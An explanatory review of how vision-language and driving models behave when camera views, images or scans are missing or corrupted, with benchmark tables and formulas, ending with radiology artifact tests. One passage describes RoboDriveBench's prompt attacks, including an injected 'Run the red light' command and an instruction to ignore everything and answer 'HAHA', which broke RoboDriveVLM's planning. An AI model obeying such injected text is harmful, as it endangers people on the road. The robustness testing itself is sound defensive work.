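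On open-ended planning questions, GPT-4o's judge score rose from 75.8 to 84.1 under camera crash, its highest in any condition. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 and Dolphins also scored higher under both camera crash and frame loss than on clean frames. With less to describe, a model may give more of the vague, cautious advice that earned a higher score in the motorcycle example. On prediction questions, which ask for particular objects, GPT-4o fell from 51.3 to 46.6 under camera crash and 46.0 under frame loss.

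The judge again penalized made-up objects only slightly. In one scene with lost frames, GPT-4o listed objects visible in the remaining images, while LLaVA-NeXT tended to name objects that were in none of them. GPT-4o scored 60 points and LLaVA-NeXT 58.

### MVDriveBench: five of six views removed

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, introduced MVDriveBench, a set of 4,303 questions about 2,418 videos, and tested 23 VLMs on it. To find scenes in which the front camera is not enough, they gave Qwen3.5-397B only the front view of clips from recordings published by NVIDIA. They kept the clips it marked as situations where a driver would need more, such as lane changes and merges. They then arranged five seconds from all six cameras in a two-by-three grid. A model described each scene and wrote 12 questions about it, and people removed the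 faulty ones.

The 12 tasks form three groups. Motion tasks include tracking an object, and multi-view tasks include matching objects across cameras. Driving tasks cover what the car should do, what would happen if it did something else, and whether its behavior was reasonable. A program marks yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, and Qwen3-8B judges the rest from text alone.

Liu and colleagues ran the whole test again with only the front view. In each cell below, the first score is with six views and the second with one:

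| Model | Overall | Tracking | Cross-view consistency | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (six views only) | 88.5 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 → 78.8 | 61.2 → 59.8 | 76.7 → 76.5 | 94.0 → 92.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.3 → 78.4 | 64.3 → 65.2 | 78.0 → 87.3 | 93.9 → 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 → 65.1 | 50.7 → 25.0 | 89.4 → 42.7 | 97.0 → 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 → 55.6 | 49.2 → 20.6 | 91.1 → 40.5 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
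| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 → 52.4 | 42.3 → 15.1 | 63.5 → 16.5 | 97.8 → 98.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 45.7 → 44.1 | 15.9 → 12.1 | 82.7 → 58.6 | 98.6 → 97.0 |

Overall scores fell for 21 of the 23 models, by up to 17 points. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the questions depend strongly on several views. The large losses in tracking support this interpretation, but GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Gemini-3-Pro lost nothing. If most questions required the other five cameras, the strongest models should have lost a lot too. Either the front view is enough for many of the questions, or these models are good at inferring the answer from the wording. A test without images would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

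On the cross-view task, three models scored exactly 14.6 with six views and four scored exactly 14.3 with one view, which suggests that these models gave the same answer to every question. If the task consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, always giving the opposite answer would score about 85, not far below InternVL3-78B's 91.1. That model's fall to 40.5 might then be partly due to a change in its default answer, and not only to a loss of information.

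Liu and colleagues also replaced the videos with written captions, and all the models they tested this way scored lower on cross-view consistency. A caption contains only what its writer chose to mention, so the drop shows that the captions left out details the questions needed, not how well the models had used the video. The annotated object lists that Yu and colleagues put in their prompts were a much more complete substitute for the images.

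### Why a high planning score is a warning

With only the front view left out of six, ten models still scored above 95 on planning, and nine of them outscored people who had all six views. GLM-4.1V-9B's score rose from 29.0 to 85.9. Removing the other views can't have added information about the sides and rear of the car, but it may have made the front view easier to process.

A plan to change lanes should depend on whether another car is alongside. Drivers usually look first, so suppose the next lane was free in 95 of 100 recorded lane changes. A model that always approves the lane change would score 95% with or without the rear cameras. That average would hide the failures that matter for safety, because all five errors would be cases where a car was in the way.

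Not every planning question needs several views, which could be a legitimate reason for some of the scores. If the light ahead is red, for example, the car should stop whatever is behind it. But Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 98.6 on planning with all six views and only 12.2 on identifying the key object in the scene, so it can hardly have been reasoning from an accurate picture of the traffic. Pairs of planning questions that differ only in what the rear cameras show would reveal whether a model uses those cameras, because a model that ignores them would get one question in each pair wrong.

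Liu and colleagues also ran several driving and robotics models in AlpaSim, a simulator in which the model's steering changes what the cameras show next. Models with higher overall question scores generally drove more safely. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only a few models and excludes Alpamayo-R1 as an outlier.

### How specialist networks fill the gap

Specialist networks that map the space around the car show a much clearer dependence on each camera. An occupancy network divides the surroundings into small cells and predicts which are occupied, and by what. Its overlap score, *intersection over union* (IoU), compares the set of cells it marks as occupied, $P$, with the truly occupied set, $G$:

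$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Cells that are empty in both sets don't count, so a network that labels every cell empty scores zero. In *M2-Occ*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed camera views from SurroundOcc, a widely used network of this kind, and then added a method to compensate for the loss. The mean IoU in the table is averaged over object and surface types, so it also reflects whether the network identified what occupies each cell.

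| Missing views | SurroundOcc IoU | With M2-Occ | SurroundOcc mean IoU | With M2-Occ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.2% | – | 17.2% | – |
| 1 | 27.7% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 26.2% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 20.2% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

M2-Occ doesn't paint a replacement picture. It estimates the features, or lists of numbers, that the image encoder would have produced for the missing view. To do this, it takes the strip of features at the edge of each neighboring view, where the cameras overlap, and puts a learned placeholder $e$ between them:

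$$f_{\text{ref}} = [\,f_{\text{left}}^{\text{edge}},\; e,\; f_{\text{right}}^{\text{edge}}\,], \qquad \hat{f} = D(f_{\text{ref}} + p)$$

Here $p$ encodes position and $D$ is a small transformer that fills in the middle. During training, Lin and colleagues hide views at random and penalize the squared difference between $\hat{f}$ and the features of the real image. A second component stores a typical feature list for each class, such as car or road. It adds these lists to each cell in proportion to the network's predicted class probabilities, which pulls unclear cells toward one of the known classes.

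The first component accounted for nearly all of the improvement in IoU. With three views missing, it raised the score from 20.0% to 26.1%, and the class memory added another 0.1 points. It also recovered large surfaces better than small objects. When the rear camera was missing, it raised overall IoU from 23.5% to 27.9% and the score for drivable road from 28.1% to 34.2%, but lowered the score for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0%. A pedestrian in the middle of the missing image doesn't appear in the neighboring views, so M2-Occ has nothing from which to rebuild one. With five cameras missing, three of the missing views have no working neighbor, so the network fills them in mostly from what roads usually look like.

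The repair also takes time. Processing took 0.50 seconds without it, 0.77 seconds with one view to rebuild and 1.25 seconds with five.

Networks that draw road maps show a similar dependence. Hao, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMap*, removed one view at a time from MapTR, which locates lane dividers, road edges and crossings. Its average precision fell from 50.3 to 28.5 without the rear view and 31.3 without the front view. Removing any one of the other views lowered it only to between 43.7 and 46.1. This may be partly because the map extends 30 meters ahead and behind but 15 meters to each side. SafeMap uses all the remaining views, with more weight on those closest to the missing one, and trains its overhead map features to match those from a complete set of cameras. Its average precision was 40.5 without the rear view and 42.4 without the front.

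These repairs are educated guesses about areas that no camera captures. Lin and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty to future work, so a car using M2-Occ would also need a way to identify which parts of the map the network had filled in.

### One question about an absent rear view

Suppose the rear camera is dead and someone asks whether the vehicle behind is turning left, going ahead or turning right. The correct answer is "going ahead". A model might respond in any of these ways:

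| Response | Basis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Justified: "Going ahead. The rear left camera shows its front corner, and it has followed our lane over the last three frames." | A neighboring view and earlier frames | Correct |
| Guess: "Going ahead. It is centered in its lane and shows no sign of turning." | None; the details are invented | Correct |
| Abstention: "The rear image is black and no other view shows that position. I can't tell, so allow for a vehicle close behind." | The missing image itself | Wrong |

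The first two responses choose the same option, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. A tester could tell them apart by swapping in a rear left view and earlier frames in which the vehicle turns, which would change the justified answer but not the guess.

DriveBench contains almost the same question, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 75 on it with or without the image. When the rear view was black, the model had no other camera view or earlier frame to use, so it could not make a justified choice.

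The scoring rule could make it worthwhile for models to abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, that threshold is 75%. "Going ahead" is the correct answer to only half of DriveBench's perception questions, so a model shown a black image should abstain unless the question's wording gives it a strong hint.

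Ordinary accuracy scoring marks a model wrong when it answers that it can't see. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the fault in the question, some models responded that they could not determine the object's motion because the camera had crashed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for camera crash and 11 for frame loss, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell by 21 and 30. Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy rose by 7 and 11 points. The warning can't have helped it see an object in a black image, so it probably chose "going ahead" more often.

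## Does a model that steers the car depend on what its cameras see?

Vision-language-action models use their cameras, but the car's own speed and recent motion can influence the planned path much more, especially for braking. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle ahead, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path into it 58% of the time. The model's internal representation of the images contained clear evidence of the obstacle, so sharper images would probably not have helped.

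Scores on driving questions are a poor guide to whether a model's steering depends on what its cameras see. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) found no correlation across models between how accurately they answered questions about cause and effect in traffic and how accurately they planned the car's path.

### From camera frames to a path

A path is a list of *waypoints*, the positions the car should reach at fixed moments. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 64 of them, a tenth of a second apart. It takes four frames covering 0.3 seconds from each of its four cameras, according to *ReactBench-AD* (2026). It also takes an *ego history*, 16 records of the car's own motion covering 1.6 seconds, according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026). The ego history reaches back about five times as far as the images.

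The model first writes a sentence of reasoning, for example that it will slow down because the car ahead is braking. A second network then produces the path by *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_k, t_k; c)$$

Here $x_k$ is the unfinished path at step $k$, $v_\theta$ is the correction the network has learned to make, and $c$ stands for the images, the ego history and the reasoning. AutoVLA instead builds its path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). Both kinds of model can produce a path even if the images are blank.

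### Recordings and simulators

In an *open-loop* test, the model receives a moment from a recorded drive, and testers compare its path with the one the human driver took. The usual score is the average distance between the two:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at moment $t$ and $p_t$ the recorded one. Studies on nuScenes usually average the distances at one, two and three seconds. The car never follows the planned path, so a bad plan has no effect on the next frame.

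In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car along the model's planned path and renders what the cameras would capture from the new position. The model then plans another path from those images. Small errors can build up, and the car can crash. The drawback is that simulated images and drivers differ from real ones.

### The ego-motion shortcut

A car's position over the next few seconds depends mostly on its current speed. A car going 10 meters per second travels 30 meters in three seconds, or 21 if it brakes at 2 meters per second squared. In the braking case, a model that never brakes would be off by 1, 4 and 9 meters after one, two and three seconds, an average of 4.7 meters. But if only one recording in 100 requires braking, those misses add less than 5 centimeters to the average error across all recordings.

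In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a small network with no camera input had an average error on nuScenes about 20% lower than camera-based methods. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the car's past positions, giving a similar network only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". Its error was 0.35 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for VAD, a specialist network that uses both cameras and motion data. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough.

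They also tampered with VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | Path error | Collision rate | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 36.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |

Snow increased the error by 8 centimeters. The images had reduced the error by only 9 centimeters, so by this measure snow removed nearly all of their benefit. The small increase is therefore not evidence that the model is robust to snow.

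Models with a language component can take the same shortcut. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, fine-tuned VLMs on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, another collection of real drives. A version trained only on text describing the car's motion and route planned at least as well as a version with images and reasoning. A model can therefore pass the test without images, though one trained with images may still use them.

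### RoboDriveBench: damaged images and damaged prompts

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, an open-loop test on more than 5,600 nuScenes frames. Six of its scenarios corrupt the sensor data with darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain or motion blur, each at three severity levels. The other five corrupt the text prompt by scrambling characters, deleting words, adding a driver's command such as "Run the red light", adding passengers' conversation, or inserting an instruction to ignore everything and answer "HAHA".

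The table gives path errors in meters, averaged over the severity levels for the three sensor corruptions. UniAD and VAD are specialist networks and take no prompt. Liao and colleagues rebuilt two published systems, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same base VLM as their proposed model, RoboDriveVLM.

| Model | Clean | Darkness | Snow | Fog | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.81 | – |
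| VAD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.75 | – |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.92 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models withstand sensor corruption better than specialist networks. The comparison may not be fair, because DriveVLM receives two seconds of past positions and OpenEMMA five seconds of past speed and curvature, while the specialist networks UniAD and VAD apparently planned without motion data. Their errors on clean images match those that Li and colleagues measured for versions without it. When VAD's planner did have motion data, snow raised its error by 0.08 meters, compared with 0.39 meters in Liao and colleagues' tests. The two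 studies may have simulated snow differently, but motion data probably accounts for some of the language-based models' apparent robustness.

OpenEMMA's results are especially hard to interpret as evidence of robustness. Its error was 0.95 meters in the clean test, between 1.07 and 1.11 meters in all 18 combinations of sensor corruption and severity, and between 1.06 and 1.10 meters under the five prompt corruptions. If fog had caused the increase, thicker fog should have increased the error further. The increase may come from some difference in how Liao and colleagues ran the clean test. They don't report a test with the images removed, which would show how much OpenEMMA uses them.

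RoboDriveVLM receives lidar and radar data as overhead pictures alongside the camera images. The extra sensors helped in fog, even though Liao and colleagues had corrupted the lidar data too. The sensors did not help at the hardest level of darkness, where the full model's error was 0.91 meters and the camera-only version's was 0.89. Darkness doesn't affect lidar, so the full model still had intact lidar data but did not make good use of it.

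The adapted version trains on 32 extra samples before the test. It produces paths from lidar alone, from cameras alone and from all sensors together, and treats the most probable output as correct. This halved the error caused by deleted words. But the samples come from the test data, so a car would need examples of the corruption before it could adapt.

Damaged text often did more harm than damaged images. Scrambled characters raised DriveVLM's error to 1.83 meters, about twice its worst result for any sensor corruption. The "HAHA" instruction led RoboDriveVLM to produce no valid path for about half the frames, yet its average error was still 0.40 meters because the average leaves out invalid outputs. Liao and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

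$$\text{MCL2} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{error}_{\text{clean}}} \times \left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{N}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid outputs among $N$ samples. Even this is lenient. RoboDriveVLM scored 151%, as though its paths had become about 50% less accurate, when half the time it had no path at all.

### Removing, pruning and shuffling visual tokens

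He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* They tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front image and a text prompt with three seconds of the car's own motion history. The open-loop test used nuScenes. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous situations, with 30 runs per scenario.

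| Visual input | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop safety score (higher is safer) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Random noise instead of the image | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| 75% of tokens dropped at random | 0.319 m | 1.397 | 78.5% |
| All tokens shuffled | 0.318 m | 1.446 | 78.0% |
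| Tokens shuffled in blocks of eight | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error by 2.2 centimeters, or 7%, and lowered the closed-loop safety score by 15%. He et al. conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than open-loop scores suggest. That is plausible, but the closed-loop results are erratic. The model scored worse with a coarse image than with none, and better with tokens shuffled in blocks of eight than with tokens in order. It also crashed in more than three quarters of runs with a perfect image, so its safety score had little room to fall.

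One NeuroNCAP scene shows more clearly what the image contributes. A stationary vehicle blocks the car's path, and He and colleagues compare the model's behavior at the sixth step of the same run:

- With the full image, the car begins to slow down.
- With no image, it drives on, close to the path from the original recording, in which nothing blocked the road.
- With 75% of the visual tokens dropped at random, it slows less and ends up closer to the vehicle.
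- With all the visual tokens shuffled, it still slows down.

The first two results show that the image caused the braking, since the model had the same kind of text input in both cases. The third result makes sense if the vehicle fills much of the image, because a random quarter of the tokens would still include parts of it.

The result with shuffled tokens is harder to explain. Shuffling keeps the content of each token but assigns it to a random position, so the input still indicates that a vehicle is present, but not reliably where it is. The model slowed anyway, so it might also brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the lane. Moving the simulated vehicle to the curb would test this. The example comes from a single run, and the high collision rate shows that the model often braked too weakly, too late or not at all.

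### When the stated reason changes

Alpamayo models explain each path in a sentence, which could in principle warn of a camera problem. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1 with 1,996 recorded scenes and eight corruptions: four levels of noise, two of fog, a darkened image and a brightened one. The model's average error was 2.00 meters on clean images and 2.30 meters under the heaviest noise. Continuing at the current speed gave an error of 6.32 meters, so the model was doing more than holding its speed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that a trained network with only motion data would have been a harder baseline.

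They then compared each corrupted run with the clean run for the same scene. The path deviated by an average of 4.1 meters when the model's explanation stayed word for word the same, and 21.8 meters when the explanation changed. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to keeping to the lane because nothing needed attention.

Those figures are not average distances between the two paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj combine the differences at all 64 waypoints:

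$$\text{deviation} = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^2}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at waypoint $t$. If the paths were 1 meter apart throughout, the deviation would be 8 meters. A value of 21.8 therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 meters, and 4.1 to about half a meter. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count deviations above 5 meters as unsafe and describe them as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but 5 meters corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.6.

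The ratio of about five to one still holds, so a changed explanation is a useful warning sign. The explanation changed in 65% of the cases with deviations above 5 meters and in 10% of the other cases. A car on the road couldn't use this warning sign in this form, because it would need a clean copy of the corrupted image for comparison. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show whether any of these deviations would have caused a crash.

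Corruption could alter the explanation and the path separately, so the link between them does not show that the explanation controls the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing Alpamayo-R1's reasoning while leaving the images unchanged. Changing the meaning of the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.48 meters more than paraphrasing it did, whereas blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.24 meters. When the unedited reasoning included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 59 of 121 scenes. The images clearly affect this model's path, but mostly not through its stated reasons.

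### Missing the hazard or failing to act on it

When a car drives into an obstacle, the model may have failed to represent the obstacle internally, perhaps because fog hid it, or its representation of the obstacle may have had too little effect on the car's path. Restoring the image could help with the first failure but would do little for the second.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, separated the two in Alpamayo-1.5. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 meters ahead. To find out whether the obstacle was represented, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal visual data. It told the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. To find out whether the obstacle affected the path, they compared the model's plans with and without it:

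$$\Delta = D\bigl(q(o_1, e),\; q(o_0, e)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of paths the model generates, $o_1$ and $o_0$ are the images with and without the obstacle, $e$ is the ego history, which stays the same, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. In practice they used simpler measures, such as how far ahead the path goes and whether it enters the obstacle. The path entered the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. In many of the scenes where the obstacle was closest, the model braked almost to a stop, but too late.

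Ego history affected speed far more than the cameras did. In 120 recorded clips, removing it changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The cameras mattered relatively more for sideways movement, which may be part of why blanking them had such a visible effect in Manalu and colleagues' tests. The stated reasoning had the least effect. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters.

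They also report that in 273 real scenes the planned distance tracked the car's speed and had almost no correlation with the distance to a stationary object ahead. This is weaker evidence, because most of the objects were cars parked at the curb, which a good driver wouldn't brake for either.

The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. Cercola and colleagues made the vehicle ahead stop in 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 meters per second compared with runs in which the vehicle ahead drove on, but still hit it in 13 scenes. There were no collisions with that vehicle when it kept moving.

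A third possible explanation is that the path generator cannot produce a hard stop. To check, Cercola and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and adjusted the result of each flow-matching step:

$$x_{k+1} = \tilde{x}_{k+1} - \eta_k \nabla E$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{k+1}$ is the path that the ordinary step would have produced. The function $E$ grows as the path goes beyond a safe stopping point, which depends on where the obstacle is, and $\eta_k$ sets how strongly the correction pushes the path back. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that entered the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was at 8 meters, where the car sometimes had no room to stop. In the closed-loop scenes, collisions fell from 13 to zero. The generator could brake, but the hazard in the images had too little influence on it.

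The model's internal visual data can supply part of the missing signal. Cercola and colleagues read the obstacle's position from this data at simulated sites they had not used for training, which reduced the share of paths entering the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%. Using the exact position reduced it to 6.0%. The method did not transfer to a second simulator with a different visual style, and even after retraining there, it had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

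All of these hazards were simulated, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) warns that images from CARLA, the simulator used for the paired scenes, probably impair the vision of Alpamayo models, which were trained on real footage. But the closed-loop scenes are reconstructions of real drives, so unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier detects.

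For other models the evidence is thinner:

| Model | What the tests found | Failure the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Obstacle detectable internally, weak effect on braking | Present but too little effect |
| Senna | Often described the stopped vehicle, but chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases with or without it | Present but no selective effect on the decision |
| VAD | Detected objects in clean images, but blank images barely changed its path | Present but little effect, on mostly easy scenes |
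| Alpamayo R1 | Images changed the path, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not examine the representation | Undetermined |
| Impromptu-VLA | The image caused braking in one scene, but most runs ended in a crash | Undetermined |
| OpenEMMA, RoboDriveVLM | Only path errors and collision rates measured | Undetermined |

A model that ignores obstacles needs a different remedy from one that cannot detect them. The obvious remedy for ignoring them is to hide the ego history (the record of the car's own past motion) at random during training, so that the model has to rely on its cameras. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports trying this with a model for a closed-loop driving competition. In most of the collisions the car caused in early tests, there was a slower or stationary vehicle ahead and the model's planned path did not start braking. Hiding the history brought no clear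 improvement.

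## How do scan artifacts change the answers of models that read radiology images?

In published tests, mild artifacts lower accuracy on radiology questions by a few percentage points on average, while an MRI artifact that overlays one part of the body on another lowers it by 15 to 35 points. Some artifacts raise accuracy, often because they change which answer a model tends to give or whether it answers at all. Results differ on whether artifacts affect medical models less than general-purpose ones, partly because some of the medical models scored so low on clean images that their accuracy could not fall much further.

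### How artifacts arise and how programs imitate them

A computer calculates MRI and CT images from signals the scanner records, so a brief fault during the scan can affect the whole image, whereas water on a car's camera lens damages only the part of the picture behind it. Public test sets mostly contain finished images, so to simulate a fault realistically, a program converts the image back into approximate scanner signals, damages those and recalculates the image. The formulas below are standard, though studies vary the details.

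An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the wave patterns of different widths that add up to an image, and often needs minutes to collect them all. If the patient moves partway through, some frequencies describe the body in one position and some in another. The image then shows blur and *ghosts*, faint shifted copies of the anatomy. A program can reproduce this from a clean image $I$:

$$I' = \Bigl|\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Bigl\{\sum_j m_j \cdot \mathcal{F}\{T_j I\}\Bigr\}\Bigr|$$

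Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into frequencies, $T_j I$ is the image with the patient in position $j$, and $m_j$ selects the frequencies the scanner measured while the patient was in that position.

*Aliasing* occurs when the body extends beyond the scanner's field of view. The part outside folds back and lands on the opposite side, so the back of the head may overlap the nose. Discarding every second line of frequencies has a similar effect. In an image of height $H$, each pixel becomes the average of two places half an image apart:

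$$I'(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,I(x,y) + I(x,\,y + H/2)\,\bigr]$$

An *uneven field*, or bias field, makes some regions of an MRI image brighter than others because the scanner's radio coils don't reach all tissue equally well. Programs simulate it by multiplying the image by a smooth pattern, $I' = I \cdot e^{P}$, where $P$ is a polynomial in $x$ and $y$ with random coefficients.

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from hundreds of angles and measures how much each ray weakens. Lowering the dose protects the patient but leaves fewer photons to count, which makes the image grainy. If the scanner sends $N_0$ photons along a ray and the tissue weakens the ray by a factor of $e^{-p}$, the count $N$ and the resulting estimate of $p$ are

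$$N \sim \text{Poisson}(N_0\, e^{-p}), \qquad p' = -\ln\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The variance of $p'$ is roughly $e^{p}/N_0$, so noise grows quickly with thickness. Doubling the soft tissue in the ray's path from 15 to 30 centimeters makes the variance about 20 times as large.

With *sparse views*, the scanner measures from fewer angles to save time or dose, and the image shows regular stripes. A program simulates this by calculating the rays for a clean image and leaving out most of the angles. Metal implants block nearly all the photons at some angles and absorb the less energetic ones first, which violates the assumptions behind the reconstruction and causes bright and dark streaks around the metal. A program simulates these streaks by inserting a metal shape into the image, calculating the weakened rays and reconstructing the image from them.

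Ordinary X-rays, like photographs, can be hazy or badly exposed. Some photons bounce off tissue and hit the detector in the wrong place, and this *scatter* adds a haze that lowers contrast. A simple way to imitate it is to add a heavily blurred copy of the image to the original. Too little exposure makes the image grainy, while too much saturates the detector and removes detail from the regions that absorb least, such as the lungs. A program can imitate exposure error by rescaling the brightness, cutting off values beyond the detector's range and adding noise where photons are scarce.

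Many tests add independent random noise of the same strength to every pixel, which leaves every edge in place. Noise in real low-dose scans is worst behind thick or dense tissue, while ghosts, folded anatomy and metal streaks create edges and shadows that a model could mistake for disease. Results with generic noise are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle these artifacts.

### Weak artifacts in MRI, OCT and X-ray images

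Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested five model families on 200 images of each of three types, half of them normal. The diseased images were brain MRI scans with tumors, chest X-rays with pneumonia or COVID-19, and retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the eye. A program added noise, motion, a bias field, rotation or cropping. Each came in a weak setting that left the image readable and a strong one that did not. (At the strong settings, models flagged poor quality in fewer than one image in five.)

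The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. Unlike the others, which write their answers as text, BiomedCLIP compares the image with a short description of each possible answer and picks the closest match.

The table shows average results with weak artifacts. Cheng and colleagues report relative changes, and the last column converts them approximately into percentage points.

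| Image type | Clean accuracy | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | −2.2 |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | −5.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | −6.3 |

Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on these balanced sets, so clean images raised accuracy by only 10 to 15 points above that baseline. Weak artifacts removed about 15% of that gain for MRI scans and more than half of it for OCT and X-rays. These percentages are rough because refusals count as wrong answers, which can push a model's accuracy below 50%.

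Individual changes were much larger. Weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's score on chest X-rays from 76.0%, one of the best clean scores, to 46.6%, a relative fall of 38.5% that left it no better than guessing. In contrast, Llama 3.2 and MedGemma scored poorly on clean images, because Llama 3.2 called most images diseased and MedGemma called most of them normal.

The X-ray and OCT results are less realistic than the MRI results because Cheng and colleagues applied the same five artifacts to all three image types with TorchIO, a software library whose motion and bias-field functions imitate MRI artifacts. A chest X-ray takes a fraction of a second, so movement blurs it instead of producing ghosts. X-ray machines also lack the radio coils that can brighten one side of an MRI image.

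As a check, Cheng and colleagues tested the models on back-of-the-eye photographs with real quality problems. Most models again did worse on flawed but readable images. MedGemma had the largest drop. Its accuracy fell by 41%, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it correctly classified as normal, fell by 77.5%. However, the good and poor photographs were different images, so the poor set may also have contained harder cases.

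### When an artifact raises accuracy

Cropping brain MRI images raised the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 65% to 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping helped by removing the blank border and enlarging the brain in the image, where tumors tend to be big and central. This is plausible, and if it is right, light cropping prepares the image more than it damages it. The benefit was less clear for the other image types.

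GPT-4o's accuracy on brain MRI rose by 8.9% (relative) when the images had a bias field, probably because it refused fewer questions. The bias field is very unlikely to have made tumors easier to see. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal as an error, and they found that some models answered more MRI questions when the images had weak artifacts. Comparing GPT-4o's diagnoses on only the questions it answered under both conditions would show whether they changed.

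A shift toward one answer can also raise accuracy. BiomedCLIP scored 77.0% on clean MRI scans and 80.1% on scans with weak noise, while its sensitivity, the share of tumors it detected, fell from 95.0% to 78.2%. On 100 diseased and 100 normal scans, those figures imply that missed tumors rose from 5 to about 22 and false alarms fell from 41 to about 18. The model made fewer errors overall, but missing more tumors is dangerous in a screening tool.

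On X-rays, the Claude models shifted the other way, and their sensitivity rose while their accuracy fell. Healthy lungs look dark and pneumonia shows up as pale patches, so an artifact that whitens the lungs can make a healthy patient look ill.

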